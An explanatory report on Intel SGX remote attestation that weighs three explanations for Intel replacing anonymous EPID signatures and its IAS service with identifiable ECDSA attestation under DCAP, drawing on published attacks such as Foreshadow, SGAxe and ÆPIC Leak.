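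Intel's software treats a revoked key or an invalid signature as a final failure. It leaves the customer to judge other results, such as an outdated platform or a setting that needs to change. Expired collateral produces a warning but does not by itself make verification fail. The strictest policy accepts only a fully up-to-date platform with unexpired collateral.

A company with a looser policy can use other data the software returns. This includes a date that shows the server has the fixes for all relevant security advisories published up to then. The company could use it to require the fix for an earlier flaw while giving the provider time to install the latest update. The software also returns the PPID, which Intel suggests using for "platform ownership checks". The company could compare the PPID with a list of the provider's servers. As with EPID, the company must also check the fingerprint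 of the program in its enclave.

A server's rating can depend on which version of TCB Info is used to check it. Intel commonly publishes an "early" version on the day it discloses a flaw and makes it the "standard" version 12 months later, although its guide to the caching service still gives a gap of about six weeks. Customers who do not specify a version get the standard one, so with a 12-month gap they could see an unpatched server rated as up to date for most of a year after Intel disclosed the flaw. Fortanix, a confidential-computing company, warned that several versions are valid at once and that someone might give a verifier an older one. TCB Info contains a sequence number, so Fortanix can set a minimum and reject anything older. Intel also lets customers request a particular version by that number, which helps if a second flaw appears before the 12 months are up.

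### Caching and refreshing the collateral

Many data centre operators do not let their servers reach the internet, and they wanted attestation that did not depend on an outside service. Intel supplies a reference caching service that a provider can modify and run on its own network. The service stores PCK certificates, CRLs, TCB Info and quoting enclave identities, and it uses the QE_ID to find the certificate for a particular server.

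Intel's design guide describes three ways to fill the cache. In lazy mode, the service contacts Intel when it lacks a requested item, so it needs a continuous connection. In request mode, it fetches the data when the provider registers a server. In offline mode, an administrator exports the list of servers, obtains the data on a machine with internet access and loads it into the cache. Lazy mode brings back some of the dependence on Intel, because an outage at Intel can interrupt attestation when the cache lacks a requested item.

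Intel lets the data centre choose its refresh schedule, but requires it to replace each item before that item expires. Intel's sample TCB Info file was issued on 13 April 2022, with its next update due on 13 May. A customer on Intel's support forum, jun_kimura_dc, cited an Intel guide that sets a 30-day validity period for TCB Info and quoting enclave identities. CRLs have their own next-update dates.

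A provider can refresh more often than this, and in lazy mode it can schedule daily or weekly updates. Frequent updates matter because a customer who relies on a cached CRL will not learn that a certificate has been revoked until the cache has the new list. IAS checked every EPID quote against Intel's own lists.

The scheduled updates leave out PCK certificates because fetching them for every server would create too much traffic. These certificates last for years, but a server needs a new one after a patch changes its security level, and an administrator has to refresh them separately. Until then, the cache supplies the best match among the certificates it already has, so a fully patched server can still appear out of date.

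The company can safely use its provider's cache, within limits. Intel signs all the collateral, so the provider cannot alter a CRL or make up a security level. But the provider can withhold a newer file while the old one remains valid, which is another reason for the company to set a minimum sequence number.

### What each party learns

With ECDSA attestation, the customer learns which machine it is using, but Intel need not see the check. EPID did the reverse.

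| Who learns it | With EPID and IAS | With ECDSA and DCAP |
|---|---|---|
| The customer, from the quote | The chip's group and the program it is running; in linkable mode, also a pseudonym specific to that customer | The PPID, processor model, security level and program |
| Two customers who compare records | Nothing that links their quotes to one chip | Whether they used the same machine |
| Intel, when it issues keys or certificates | The PPID and security version | The PPID, the available security levels and the account that requested the certificate |
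| Intel, when a customer checks a quote | The customer, the program and the 64 bytes, but not the chip | Nothing, if the customer checks it with cached collateral |
| The provider | The program and its signer | The program and its signer |

A customer who downloads TCB Info or a CRL directly from Intel reveals which processor model or certificate authority they are interested in, but not which machine. A provider that fetches certificates for its whole fleet gives Intel a list of machines, but doesn't reveal which customers later use them.

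This privacy from Intel depends on who verifies the quote. The ECDSA format lets a customer verify it without Intel. If the customer instead sends it to Trust Authority, Intel's hosted service, Intel receives both the customer's request and a quote that identifies the machine, a combination IAS never had.

The PPID identifies a machine, but nothing in the certificate connects it to an owner or a location. The company can tell that today's server is the one it used yesterday, but it needs another record to tell whose server it is. The provider has such a record in its inventory. Intel has a partial one, because it knows which account requested the certificate, but that account may not belong to the owner.

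The quote format has an optional field for details such as the customer, geography or network, and the PCK signature covers it. The signature would show that a quoting enclave included the details, but not that they were true. An enclave cannot determine for itself which country it is in, so a location in this field would be only as reliable as the person or system that supplied it.

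## First explanation: data-centre customers wanted to verify for themselves

Intel says its customers asked for the change. In the December 2018 article that introduced DCAP, Intel wrote that while designing SGX, it had noticed a lack of services that let people use the TPM for general-purpose attestation. It therefore built IAS, a free attestation service for SGX, and based it on EPID to protect users' privacy. Since then, Intel had received "consistent feedback" that large enterprises and service providers wanted to build their own attestation capabilities.

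Intel gave a similar reason for dropping EPID from its newer Xeon Scalable chips. In a support note last reviewed on 28 October 2022, Intel said it had done so "primarily" because data-centre customers had moved to ECDSA attestation, which gave them more control and made them less reliant on Intel's infrastructure.

These statements deserve some weight because Intel made the decision, gave its reasons well before it closed IAS, and gains little by announcing that customers want to depend on it less. Its researchers Knauth, Steiner and colleagues had also written, in *Integrating Intel SGX Remote Attestation with Transport Layer Security* (2018), that ECDSA suited data centres where EPID's privacy was unnecessary or where contacting Intel for every attestation was impractical.

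However, Intel offered customers only two options, either anonymous signatures that only Intel would verify or identifiable signatures that they could verify themselves. Customers who objected only to Intel's service would have moved to ECDSA as readily as those who objected to anonymity, so the move doesn't show which objection they had.

Customers who needed large enclaves on an Ice Lake server had to give up EPID. Intel's current attestation page lists large enclaves, which are available on Xeon Scalable and Xeon 6 processors, among the reasons to use ECDSA attestation. Ice Lake servers had been on sale for about 18 months by October 2022, so the removal of EPID may have caused some of the customer movement that Intel cited as its reason for removing EPID.

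### Four problems with Intel's service

Intel's guide to DCAP lists four limitations that customers could overcome by running their own attestation. The 2019 edition, the *Orientation Guide*, lists the same four. We can separate the attestation service from the signature scheme by imagining that Intel had kept EPID but published the group public keys and revocation lists, so that customers could verify quotes themselves.

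Intel first lists organisations whose machines cannot reach internet services at run time. With local EPID verification, they would not have had to contact Intel about each quote. A verifier would have needed the group's public key, the revocation lists and a record of which groups were out of date. Intel could have signed all of these for data centres to cache, as they now cache ECDSA collateral. The server also needs the signature revocation list before it signs a quote, but could have fetched it from the same cache.

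Even with IAS, one call to Intel could serve many customers. The signed report from IAS includes the original quote, so anyone can check it later. Knauth and colleagues built servers that obtain this report and embed it in the certificate they show to every client that connects over TLS, the protocol that secures web connections. The clients then don't need to contact Intel.

Issuing keys to isolated servers would have been harder under EPID, because a machine needs a two-way exchange with Intel each time it joins a group. A proxy could relay the messages, but on a network with no outside connection, an administrator would have to carry them back and forth for every server. An ECDSA server derives its own keys, so the administrator only has to export a list of servers and bring back their certificates. Intel's software did not provide all of this advantage at first, because in 2019 the company's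 sample caching service still needed internet access at run time to fetch PCK certificates.

The second limitation concerns organisations that do not want to outsource trust decisions. Local EPID verification would have suited them about as well as ECDSA, because they would have checked the signatures themselves and set their own policy on outdated machines. Both systems depend on Intel to decide which chips are genuine and to publish the revocation lists.

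Intel's third concern is peer-to-peer applications, which benefit from not having a single verifier. Chen and colleagues give the example of blockchains that use SGX to keep contracts confidential, where thousands of nodes may need to check one another frequently. They argue that one internet service could not handle that many checks. With local EPID verification, every node could hold the group public key and check its peers directly.

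Signature revocation would have complicated this. If a node showed one EPID quote to all its peers, any peer with a newer signature revocation list would reject it. Nodes would all have to use the same version of the list or sign again. With ECDSA, a node can show everyone the same quote, and each peer checks it against its own copy of the CRL.

The last limitation is that some environments have requirements that conflict with EPID's privacy. Local verification cannot solve this, because the conflict is with anonymity itself. Intel does not specify these requirements in the guide, but on its current page it describes the need as preventing "platform anonymity where it is not permitted", which suggests rules that require an organisation to know which machine did what.

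EPID's linkable signatures could have met some of these requirements. Intel explained in its September 2016 white paper *A Cost-Effective Foundation for End-to-End IoT Security* that a service provider could use EPID to recognise a particular device's transactions if both parties agreed, for example to meter a premium service. Similarly, a data-centre owner could have each server sign under a fixed name at installation, record the resulting pseudonym, and match later quotes to its inventory. The owner would have to repeat this whenever a server joined a new group. An auditor who used a different name could not match the records, and a strict rule might not accept pseudonyms at all.

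Only this last limitation is a reason to give up anonymity. Intel could have dealt with the other three, somewhat less conveniently, by letting customers verify EPID signatures.

### The EPID verifier that Intel already had

In EPID's general design, as Intel describes it, verifiers check signatures themselves, so Intel would not have had to invent local verification. Intel published a software kit for this, which includes a library for building a verifier, according to Intel's *What's Included in the SDK*. Intel's *Signing and Verification Tutorial* explains how verifiers use revocation lists and shows a command-line program that checks a signature on the developer's own computer. Intel had released the technology as open source by September 2016, more than two years before it announced DCAP.

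Intel was promoting EPID for data centres at the time. In the 2016 white paper, it told makers of connected devices that "massive numbers" of Intel servers in public clouds and company data centres already supported EPID, and that cloud providers only needed to add software and procedures. It also suggested that another company could act as the certificate authority and handle revocation. The paper is about identifying devices in general, not about SGX quotes, but Intel evidently saw no problem then with using anonymous signatures in data centres.

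Intel chose to make SGX different. Knauth and colleagues, who worked at Intel Labs, wrote that Intel had set up a service instead of publishing the group public keys. Microsoft's *Leveraging Attestations with Trusted Execution Environment (TEE) based applications on Azure* (2020), a draft guide for developers, also describes this as Intel's choice.

To reverse that choice, Intel would have had to publish the keys, the lists and the status of each group, and release a quoting enclave that did not encrypt its signatures to Intel. The quoting enclave is software, so early Skylake machines could probably have used the new version. DCAP, by contrast, needed processors with Flexible Launch Control. The kit shows that EPID itself did not force customers to go through Intel. It does not prove that local verification would have worked well across a large cloud, where long revocation lists could have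 slowed it down.

Intel could also have added anonymity on top of ECDSA. Chen and colleagues sketched a version of their system in which a server identifies itself with an ECDSA quote to an enclave that issues keys. That enclave checks the quote, gives the server an EPID key and does not record or pass on the server's certificate. Customers can then verify the server's quotes without Intel and without learning which server signed them. Two years earlier, Jackson's *Trust is in the Keys of the Beholder* (2017) had proposed several attestation schemes that depended less on Intel, including one that used anonymous quotes.

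### What customers said they wanted

"Customer demand" could mean that customers wanted to verify quotes without Intel, or that they wanted to know which machine produced each quote. Customers' public statements from the years when Intel was deciding are mostly about verifying without Intel.

Microsoft, which offers SGX servers through its Azure cloud, explained its objections to IAS in the 2020 guide. For security reasons, it did not want every SGX machine to have an outbound connection to an external service. Losing the connection to Intel could also interrupt attestation, whereas a provider with its own service and cache could keep attesting. Microsoft also said that a provider might want more control over attestation and more freedom to build SGX into a wider system.

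Its final objection was that having the EPID key "under Intel control" could conflict with the confidentiality needs of the provider or its customers. This objection was to Intel's role, and it was a reason for more privacy, not less. Microsoft did not list a need to identify machines, and it already knew which servers it owned.

Microsoft has since described its cache in similar terms. In the notes to a software library for Azure, Microsoft (2024) wrote that the cache ensures "no external dependencies on Intel" for workloads running there. The data still comes from Intel and relies on Intel's certificates, so Azure is independent only in the sense that it keeps working if Intel's servers are unavailable. On a help page, Microsoft also gives high availability and less reliance on external services as reasons to use the cache.

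Microsoft does use machine identities. The attestation service in its 2020 guide uses the encrypted PPID to look up the certificate of a server that Microsoft has registered. But this lookup is necessary only because ECDSA attestation gives every server its own certificate.

Not every customer was eager to take over verification. A user named Armin was using IAS with EPID and understood that switching to ECDSA would mean losing some privacy guarantees. Armin asked on Intel's support forum whether IAS would still work with a processor that supported only ECDSA. Intel's support staff replied that it would not, and that service providers "must build their own attestation service", so Armin would have to take over verification to use the newer chips.

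A company's choice of platform is weaker evidence of what it wanted than its stated reasons are. For example, the messaging service Signal runs its contact discovery service in SGX enclaves on Azure, according to CyberInsider. The service identifies which of a user's contacts are on Signal without exposing the address book to Signal's servers. Its use of Azure suggests that Signal found the available attestation acceptable, but not that it asked for identifiable signatures.

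Blockchain companies have asked for identity much more explicitly. Much of their discussion concerns Trust Domain Extensions (TDX), a newer Intel technology that isolates a whole virtual machine and also uses PCK certificates. TDX, like SGX, is not designed to protect against someone with physical access to the hardware, and ordinary attestation shows what code is running but not where. *Proof of Cloud* (Rezabek, Mahhouk and colleagues, 2025) therefore argues for tying an attested machine to a known data centre.

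Flashbots, a blockchain company where several of these researchers work, now supports such a check. Its software extracts the PPID from the PCK certificate and looks it up in a public registry of Google's machines. Phala, which runs a cloud for confidential computing, binds each server to a unique hardware identifier. Users can then confirm the server's location, and Phala can exclude a machine that someone has moved. Both companies, along with Secret Network, Oasis and others, belong to an alliance that promotes these checks, according to iExec's *Proof of Cloud*.

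These demands came too late to explain Intel's decision, because Intel launched servers without EPID in April 2021. A developer at the blockchain company Ritual says in *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* that they wrote about the problem in mid-2024, and Rezabek and colleagues published in October 2025.

The underlying concern is older, though, and can sometimes be met without identifying the machine. Chen and colleagues describe VC3, a 2015 system for analysing data in the cloud, in which a second enclave added the cloud provider's own signature to Intel's attestation to prove that the provider possessed the machine. Similarly, if Google's servers had their own EPID group, a signature could show that a machine belonged to Google without showing which one it was. Phala's wish to exclude a single relocated server would be harder to satisfy, because an anonymous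 scheme would have to reject that server without identifying it.

Identification can also harm cloud customers. Chen and colleagues warned that an attacker renting space in a public cloud could use PCK certificates to help carry out a co-location attack, in which the attacker gets onto the same physical machine as the victim and spies from there. A customer might therefore want to know which server it is using but not want other customers to know.

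### Intel's return as a verifier

Intel's next attestation service seems at odds with its claim that customers wanted to rely on Intel less. In December 2018, Intel had no plans to run a verification service for ECDSA quotes, but in September 2023 it launched one. In *Intel® Trust Authority Attestation Service Now in General Availability*, Intel vice-president Rao invited customers to subscribe to the service, previously code-named Project Amber. IT Brew's *Intel rolls out security attestation feature for sensitive environments* (2023) reported that the security companies Thales and Zscaler were already using it. Intel now provides it free, with optional paid support.

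Customers do not have to use Trust Authority. SGX customers had to send EPID quotes to Intel, but they can have ECDSA quotes checked by Trust Authority, another service or their own verifier. Azure offered this choice. Microsoft announced in *Azure confidential computing on 4th Gen Intel Xeon Scalable Processors* that its own attestation service would be standard, and that it would also work with Intel on Project Amber. Trust Authority is therefore consistent with the view that customers wanted an alternative to Intel, but it is evidence against the stronger claim that they did not want Intel to verify their quotes.

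Intel also promotes the service as independent of the cloud provider. In *Determine security ramifications to protect personal data and information*, Intel observed that infrastructure providers often attest to their own systems, and argued that a neutral third party had become "imperative" for sensitive work. Intel is separate from the cloud provider, though it is not neutral about its own chips.

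A cloud provider such as Microsoft benefits from running verification on its own network. A company renting a server from that provider gains much less, because the provider it is trying to check is also doing the checking. Chen and colleagues warned that if a provider kept the PCK certificates to itself and ran the only verifier, it could run enclave programs on machines without SGX and still report that verification had succeeded. The Ritual developer objected that Azure's attestation service is a "proprietary black box" whose signature customers have to trust. According to Microsoft's help page, the service runs in an SGX enclave and customers can check that enclave's quote for themselves, which partly answers the objection.

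Many customers may not want to run a verifier. Intel advertises Trust Authority as a way to avoid the "cost and complexity" of building an attestation service. The feedback Intel reported in 2018 came from large enterprises and service providers, which could afford to build one.

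## Second explanation: anonymous keys were hard to revoke

Intel could have addressed most of its customers' complaints by letting them verify EPID signatures, so it may have had its own reason for giving up anonymity. The most likely reason is that anonymous keys were hard to revoke. Brickell and Li had expected revocation to be rare because extracting a key would take a physical attack, but starting in 2018, researchers extracted SGX attestation keys using only software.

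Software attacks are easy to repeat, and Intel can revoke a stolen anonymous key only if it has a copy of the key or a suspect signature. A careful thief can avoid revealing either by keeping the key secret and producing unlinkable signatures without drawing suspicion. If signatures identified the chip, verifiers could at least notice the same machine appearing in two places. On this view, Intel adopted identifiable keys because it could no longer keep track of stolen anonymous ones.

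### Software that extracted the keys

*Foreshadow* (Van Bulck, Minkin and colleagues, 2018) extracted attestation keys from SGX and warned that these keys affected "millions of devices". An attacker with such a key can run a program outside any enclave and sign a quote stating that an enclave protects it. Verifiers cannot tell this fake quote from one signed by any other member of the key's group, so one stolen key casts doubt on every key in the group.

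Foreshadow worked on three generations of Intel processors (Skylake, Kaby Lake and Coffee Lake), according to *SoK*, a 2022 survey of SGX attacks by van Schaik, Seto and colleagues, better known as SGX.Fail. Security Boulevard's *New Foreshadow Vulnerabilities Defeat Memory Defenses on Intel CPUs* (2018) reports that Intel learned of the flaw in January 2018 and that its security team then found two related flaws that affected other software. Intel updated the processors' microcode, the low-level code they load each time they start. Owners also had to turn off Hyper-Threading, which lets one core run two tasks at once, before IAS would rate their machines as fully trusted. Anjuna, which sells software for SGX users, quoted the Foreshadow researchers as blaming a bug in Intel's implementation rather than the design of SGX.

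Intel received a report of another attack in the same month. In *CacheQuote*, Dall, De Micheli and colleagues recovered the secret f from a laptop with a Skylake processor, the Core i7-6500U. They did not obtain the certificate that completes the private key, so they could not forge quotes. But f alone lets an attacker identify every signature the chip has made or will make with that key, so the attack threatened EPID's anonymity.

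Only Intel could have used this attack in practice, because the quoting enclave encrypts its signatures to Intel. Intel would also have needed control of the machine's operating system. To test the attack, Dall and colleagues had to substitute their own encryption key. They gave Signal as an example of a possible victim, because it wanted to hide from the attestation provider which servers ran its contact discovery service. Although the flaw, CVE-2018-3691, did not make stolen keys harder to revoke, it weakened the argument for accepting anonymous keys, because Intel's software had failed to provide the privacy that justified them.

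Two years later, in *SGAxe*, van Schaik, Kwong and colleagues obtained complete EPID keys, for both linkable and unlinkable signatures, from a Core i9-9900K, a Coffee Lake Refresh processor with hardware protection against Foreshadow. The machine had all of Intel's updates, and IAS rated it as trusted. The researchers then signed a quote in which the program's fingerprint read "This enclave should not be trusted", and IAS returned OK. A newer version of the IAS interface would have returned SW_HARDENING_NEEDED, but nearly every Intel machine got that result at the time, so it would not have exposed the forgery. The researchers also used the stolen key on a second machine that could not pass attestation by itself, and IAS accepted that machine as the first one.

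The underlying leak affected five processor families, from Skylake to Whiskey Lake. The researchers told Intel about it in October 2019 and published their first results on 27 January 2020. Intel scheduled the microcode fix for 9 June, so the leak was public for more than four months without a fix.

### One stolen key, many apparent machines

Anonymity makes a stolen key more useful to the thief. Van Schaik, Kwong and colleagues illustrate this with Town Crier, a service that uses SGX enclaves to supply website data to programs on a blockchain. To guard against one compromised machine, a program can query several machines and take the majority answer. But if the machines' signatures are unlinkable, a thief with one key can supply all the answers. The program might receive nine valid quotes that appear to come from nine machines, with no way to tell that one key signed them all.

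Linkable signatures would expose this trick because all nine quotes would carry the same pseudonym. The researchers were relieved that unlinkable signatures were not the recommended default for SGX. By recommending linkable ones, Intel therefore gave up some anonymity to protect against stolen keys.

This protection did not work across customers. Each customer saw a different pseudonym for the same chip, so a thief who used a stolen key once with each customer would look like an ordinary machine to all of them. With a platform certificate, customers who were willing to share their records could catch this by comparing them. This is a real security advantage of identifiable keys, but it helps only when a thief reuses a key and someone checks for the reuse.

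### Replacing every key in a group

Intel had another way to deal with quiet theft, and it did not depend on noticing the thief. In TCB recovery, Intel patches a flaw and issues fresh attestation keys to the machines that install the patch. Under EPID, recovery from a flaw in the processor worked as follows:

1. Intel releases new microcode that closes the flaw and raises the processor's security version number.
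2. The computer's manufacturer builds the microcode into an update for the BIOS. The owner installs it and restarts the machine.
3. The processor can now derive keys for the new version. The machine uses one of these to prove to Intel that it has the update, then joins a newer EPID group and gets a new signing key.
4. Intel declares the old group out of date, and IAS returns GROUP_OUT_OF_DATE for every valid signature from it.

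If a thief extracted a key before the update and kept it hidden, the key still belongs to the old group, so any customer who insists on up-to-date machines will reject it. This works even if nobody knows which machine the key came from or that it was stolen. The thief cannot use an unpatched machine to join the new group, because a processor can derive keys only for its current version and earlier ones. If the thief installs the update, the machine gets a new key, but the thief would need a new flaw to extract it.

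Recovery doesn't use the signature lists, so it removes much of the case against anonymous keys, at least for attacks that microcode can stop. It doesn't help when someone takes a single chip apart, because there may be no flaw to patch, and customers then need a way to revoke that one key. But Brickell and Li designed the lists for this rare physical attack.

Recovery was also slow. Van Schaik, Seto and colleagues collected every BIOS update they could find from six computer and motherboard manufacturers and searched them for fixes to six SGX flaws. The typical manufacturer took 52 days after a flaw became public to release fixes for half of its products. HP was the quickest, at 25 days, and Lenovo the slowest, at 125. These figures understate the delay, because they leave out products that never received a fix, and owners still had to install the updates by hand.

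Operating systems can deliver microcode faster than BIOS updates can. Microsoft shipped fixes for three of the six flaws within a week, although the others took 50 to 83 days. This did not help EPID machines regain their status, because the processor derived its keys before the operating system started. Van Schaik, Seto and colleagues report in the published version of their survey that Intel later gave DCAP platforms a way to raise the version number while running, and they proposed extending it to EPID platforms. The long wait for a BIOS update was therefore due to how Intel had built the platform, not to the anonymity of the signatures.

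### A blockchain and a film player

Delays of this kind had serious consequences for Secret Network, a blockchain that keeps transactions private by processing them in SGX enclaves. Every computer that validates its transactions holds the same 32-byte secret, from which it can derive the keys to decrypt everything on the network. Anyone could add a computer to the network if it passed attestation.

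In August 2022, researchers disclosed ÆPIC Leak, an attack that could read secrets from enclaves on newer Intel processors. Two months later, IAS still rated vulnerable machines as trusted. Intel had planned to complete recovery for EPID platforms by 7 March 2023, seven months after the disclosure. Van Schaik, Seto and colleagues bought a server with a vulnerable Xeon E-2334 processor and registered it with Secret Network for less than a dollar. They extracted the network's secret and the server's EPID key. They could then have read every user's balance and payment history, but they decrypted only their own transactions. After they told Intel, it moved recovery forward to 29 November 2022 for some platforms and January 2023 for some popular servers and desktops.

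Meanwhile, to protect itself, Secret Network first revoked its own credential for using IAS, so that no new machine could register, honest or not. *SGX.Fail*, a set of slides by Genkin and Garman, who also co-wrote the survey, calls this step a "Registration Freeze". The network then readmitted only processor types that were not vulnerable. It could recognise these by the group number in each attestation report, but it needed Intel's help because Intel does not publish which processors each number covers. Finally, it switched to a new secret, but this could not protect transactions that users had already made under the old one.

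Identifiable signatures would not have prevented the breach. The researchers' server was a genuine Intel machine that nobody had reason to suspect, and revoking it afterwards would not have made the secret safe again. Secret Network needed Intel to stop trusting a whole class of processors sooner, and the anonymous group number was enough to identify that class.

CyberLink's PowerDVD is the only program licensed to play ultra-high-definition Blu-ray discs on PCs, and it used SGX to protect the keys that decrypt them. Few film watchers update a BIOS, so CyberLink accepted machines that IAS reported as out of date, and it needed Intel to hold off on revoking old attestation keys. The researchers extracted the attestation key from a Skylake machine that had never received the 2018 patch for Foreshadow, then used it to obtain disc decryption keys from CyberLink's server. Intel had replaced the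 keys of patched machines long before, but this protected only services that rejected keys from the old group.

The theft closely resembles the one Brickell and Li imagined, in which an attacker uses an EPID key to obtain a content key. The survey suggested a remedy that leaves the chip anonymous. CyberLink could divide its users into small groups and give each group different disc keys. A pirated copy of a film would then show which group's keys had leaked, and CyberLink could revoke those keys for future discs.

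Genkin and Garman concluded that some SGX deployments need patches and new attestation results quickly while others need a long time to update, and that a single IAS "lumps everyone in the same boat". Customers could decide whether to accept an outdated machine, but Intel decided when a machine counted as outdated. Their conclusion is an argument for letting customers set their own verification policy, so it supports the first explanation more than the second. DCAP now lets customers choose between early and standard versions of TCB Info, and that choice does not depend on whether the signature identifies the chip.

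### How long the lists became

Revocation would be a more convincing cause if Intel's lists had grown too long to use. Van Schaik, Seto and colleagues tested Intel's EPID software on a small desktop computer and found that each listed signature added about five milliseconds to signing. They calculated that an attacker could make attestation take an hour for every chip in a group by getting 720,000 signatures onto the group's list. They assumed each signature would come from a different compromised machine, so at $50 for a cheap processor, the attack would cost $36 million, or less if the attacker used a virus to extract keys from other people's computers.

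The attacker might need far fewer machines, because one stolen key can make 720,000 unlinkable signatures. But the attacker would have to convince Intel that all the signatures were suspect without revealing the key, because Intel can revoke a known key with a single entry on the private-key list. Intel could also protect the uncompromised chips by moving them to a new group, though this would require another round of BIOS updates.

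The researchers concluded that Intel had designed EPID revocation for only a small number of compromised machines, and that handling more would require a completely different mechanism. That is a serious weakness when a group contains millions of machines. However, they tested revocation with lists they had generated themselves, and they gave no figures for the lists Intel actually used. While IAS was running, any registered customer could request a group's signature list and count the entries, but neither SGX.Fail nor SGAxe includes such a count. Without one, there is no evidence that long lists ever slowed SGX attestation in practice.

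### A design older than the attacks

Intel had worked out the essentials of ECDSA attestation before it heard about Foreshadow or CacheQuote. *Flexible provisioning of attestation keys in secure enclaves* (Scarlata, McKeen and colleagues, 2018), an Intel patent, describes a certification enclave whose signing key comes from a secret in the processor. Another enclave on the same machine can generate an attestation key pair, such as an ECDSA pair, and the certification enclave signs the public key. SGX servers now certify their attestation keys in much the same way.

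| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 3 June 2016 | Intel files a provisional patent application |
| 29 September 2016 | Intel files the full application |
| January 2018 | Researchers report Foreshadow and CacheQuote to Intel |
| December 2018 | Intel introduces DCAP |
| October 2019 | Researchers report the leak behind SGAxe to Intel |
| April 2021 | Intel launches Ice Lake servers without EPID |
| August 2022 | Researchers disclose ÆPIC Leak |
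| 2 April 2025 | Intel closes IAS |

The provisional application predates the first two attack reports by about 19 months, so those reports cannot have prompted the design. In the patent, Scarlata and colleagues mention revocation lists only in passing and do not present the design as a way to make revocation easier. They emphasise that different applications on one machine could use different types of key, and that companies other than the manufacturer could issue those keys. They also allow for a service that runs its own attestation system. These aims are close to what Intel later said its customers wanted.

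The patent does not show that Intel was already planning in 2016 to abandon EPID. One of its claims covers a machine that uses an EPID key for one application and an ECDSA or RSA key for another. Intel might also have worried about revocation before anyone extracted an SGX key, since Brickell and Li had described the drawbacks of their revocation lists years earlier. The 2018 attacks came too late to have prompted the alternative, but they may have been a reason for later making it the only option.

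Intel has not publicly given this reason. Neither its 2018 article introducing DCAP nor its 2022 support note on the Xeon Scalable chips mentions revocation, and revocation is not among the four limitations of IAS listed in Intel's guide. This omission is weak evidence by itself, because a company that sells security does not want to advertise that it cannot trace its stolen keys. In the support note, Intel also says only that customers' move to ECDSA was "primarily" the reason, so there may have been others.

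Intel had known about Foreshadow and CacheQuote for more than three years when it launched servers without EPID, so the attacks could have influenced that decision. But the change did not end the problem of stolen keys. Van Schaik, Seto and colleagues list Ice Lake among the processor families vulnerable to ÆPIC Leak, and in 2025 researchers extracted ECDSA attestation keys too.

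## Third explanation: the PCs that needed anonymity left the product line

Intel's stated reason for closing IAS was the age of the hardware. Intel wrote in the closure notice that many products that had used EPID "have exceeded their end of servicing lifetime dates", meaning that it no longer issues security fixes for them. Newer products supported only ECDSA, and Intel had "elected to focus future enabling support" on those. Intel did not mention stolen keys in the notice, or customers who wanted to run their own verifiers.

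This suggests a simpler account of EPID's end. Intel chose anonymous signatures to protect people who used PCs, then stopped putting SGX in PCs, and the remaining machines grew old. Intel's introduction of DCAP fits this account. In 2018, Intel said it had designed the new components with its Xeon E server processors in mind, and described IAS as a service for PCs and workstations.

### How SGX left the PC

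Intel's 10th-generation Core processors were the last PC chips with SGX. The 11th generation reached laptops in late 2020 and desktops in early 2021. According to gHacks' *Intel's dropping of SGX prevents Ultra HD Blu-Ray playback on PCs* (2022), Intel's datasheets for 11th- and 12th-generation desktop chips listed SGX as deprecated.

In late January 2022, Intel referred customers to a blog post by its vice-president Anil Rao, *Rising to the Challenge*, for an explanation. Rao wrote that Intel had shifted its plans for PCs away from SGX and towards "purpose-built security technologies" that suited its PC partners and the ways people use PCs. On Xeon servers, he wrote, SGX would go "full steam ahead". He did not say whether the attacks on SGX, the cost of maintaining it or a shortage of PC software had influenced the decision, and he did not mention attestation. The chip design did not require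 Intel to drop SGX from desktop chips. Intel based its Xeon E-2300 server processors on the same Rocket Lake design as the 11th-generation desktop chips, and it sold the server version with SGX.

The best-known use that PCs lost was playing Ultra HD Blu-ray discs. The Blu-ray Disc Association's copy-protection rules required SGX in both the processor and the motherboard's firmware, so PCs with newer chips could play ordinary Blu-ray discs but not Ultra HD ones. CyberLink, the maker of PowerDVD, explained in *Why can’t I play Ultra HD Blu-ray movies* that it could no longer feasibly support Ultra HD discs on newer processors and the latest versions of Windows. It advised customers to keep their 7th- to 10th-generation machines and, before updating Windows or Intel's drivers, to check that the update would not remove SGX. Even a 10th-generation machine may have been a doubtful choice, since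 Dell's *PowerDVD unable to play UHD-BD video* says Intel recommended against using SGX on Comet Lake, which belongs to that generation.

Forum user whatever_gong82 reported in *Cyberlink has removed 4K UHD Blu-ray support* that CyberLink dropped the feature from PowerDVD on 25 January 2024. Intel closed IAS 14 months later.

Film playback needed a protected place to keep decryption keys, and could have worked with an identifiable signature. Other uses needed anonymity. *CACTI* (Nakatsuka, Ozturk and colleagues, 2020) describes a prototype that lets people skip CAPTCHAs, the puzzles websites use to slow down automated programs. An SGX enclave on the user's PC records when the user performs certain actions, such as creating an account. A website sends the enclave a limit, such as no more than five new accounts since yesterday, and the enclave signs a statement that the user is within the limit,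 without revealing the actual number. Making and checking the proof takes less than a quarter of a second.

CACTI uses EPID signatures so that websites cannot track users. A separate authority checks the PC's attestation once and issues a new EPID key to the enclave, because using SGX's own EPID keys would have required every website to register with IAS.

This design could have kept working after IAS ended if the authority had checked ECDSA quotes instead, as in the system Chen and colleagues sketched. But it could not work on an Intel PC without SGX, so losing the enclave mattered more for this use than losing EPID. Nakatsuka and colleagues also planned a version for TrustZone, a rival technology on Arm processors.

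### The person behind a PC

A PC usually has one main user, who may use it to deal with a bank, an employer, a film service and hundreds of websites. If all of them saw the same identifier, they could link the user's activities, and one account in the user's real name would link those activities to a person. Deleting cookies or changing browsers would not prevent this, because the user cannot change the PPID.

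A cloud server's identifier mostly identifies its operator, whose name the customers already know. One server may work for many customers, and the operator may move a customer's program between servers, so a history of one machine reveals little about any one person. Most server software gains little from hiding the machine. Sharemind, for example, does not require EPID's anonymity, according to its documentation.

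There are exceptions. If one customer rents a whole server for a year, the server's identifier also identifies that customer for the year. If someone runs a blockchain node at home, the machine does a server's job, but its identifier identifies a person. The privacy at stake depends on whom the identifier identifies, and the type of processor is only a rough guide to that.

### What happens when servicing ends

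Intel sets two dates for each processor family. On the first, it stops issuing regular functional and security updates. On the second, it ends the extended servicing that some customers can arrange. For most of the older PC chips, the two dates are the same.

For machines that use ECDSA attestation, these dates eventually change the result that a verifier sees. Intel explained on its support forum that the change comes with the next TCB recovery rather than on the date itself. If the first date has passed, the TCB Info for that processor type gains the notice INTEL-DOC-10000. If the second has passed, it gains INTEL-DOC-10001, and Intel warns that a platform with this notice will not get any positive attestation result. By then Intel has stopped assessing the processor for vulnerabilities, and the owner cannot restore the machine's status because there is no update to install.

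The rule applies to the newest version of TCB Info, so customers who use the standard version may keep getting a good result for up to a year longer.

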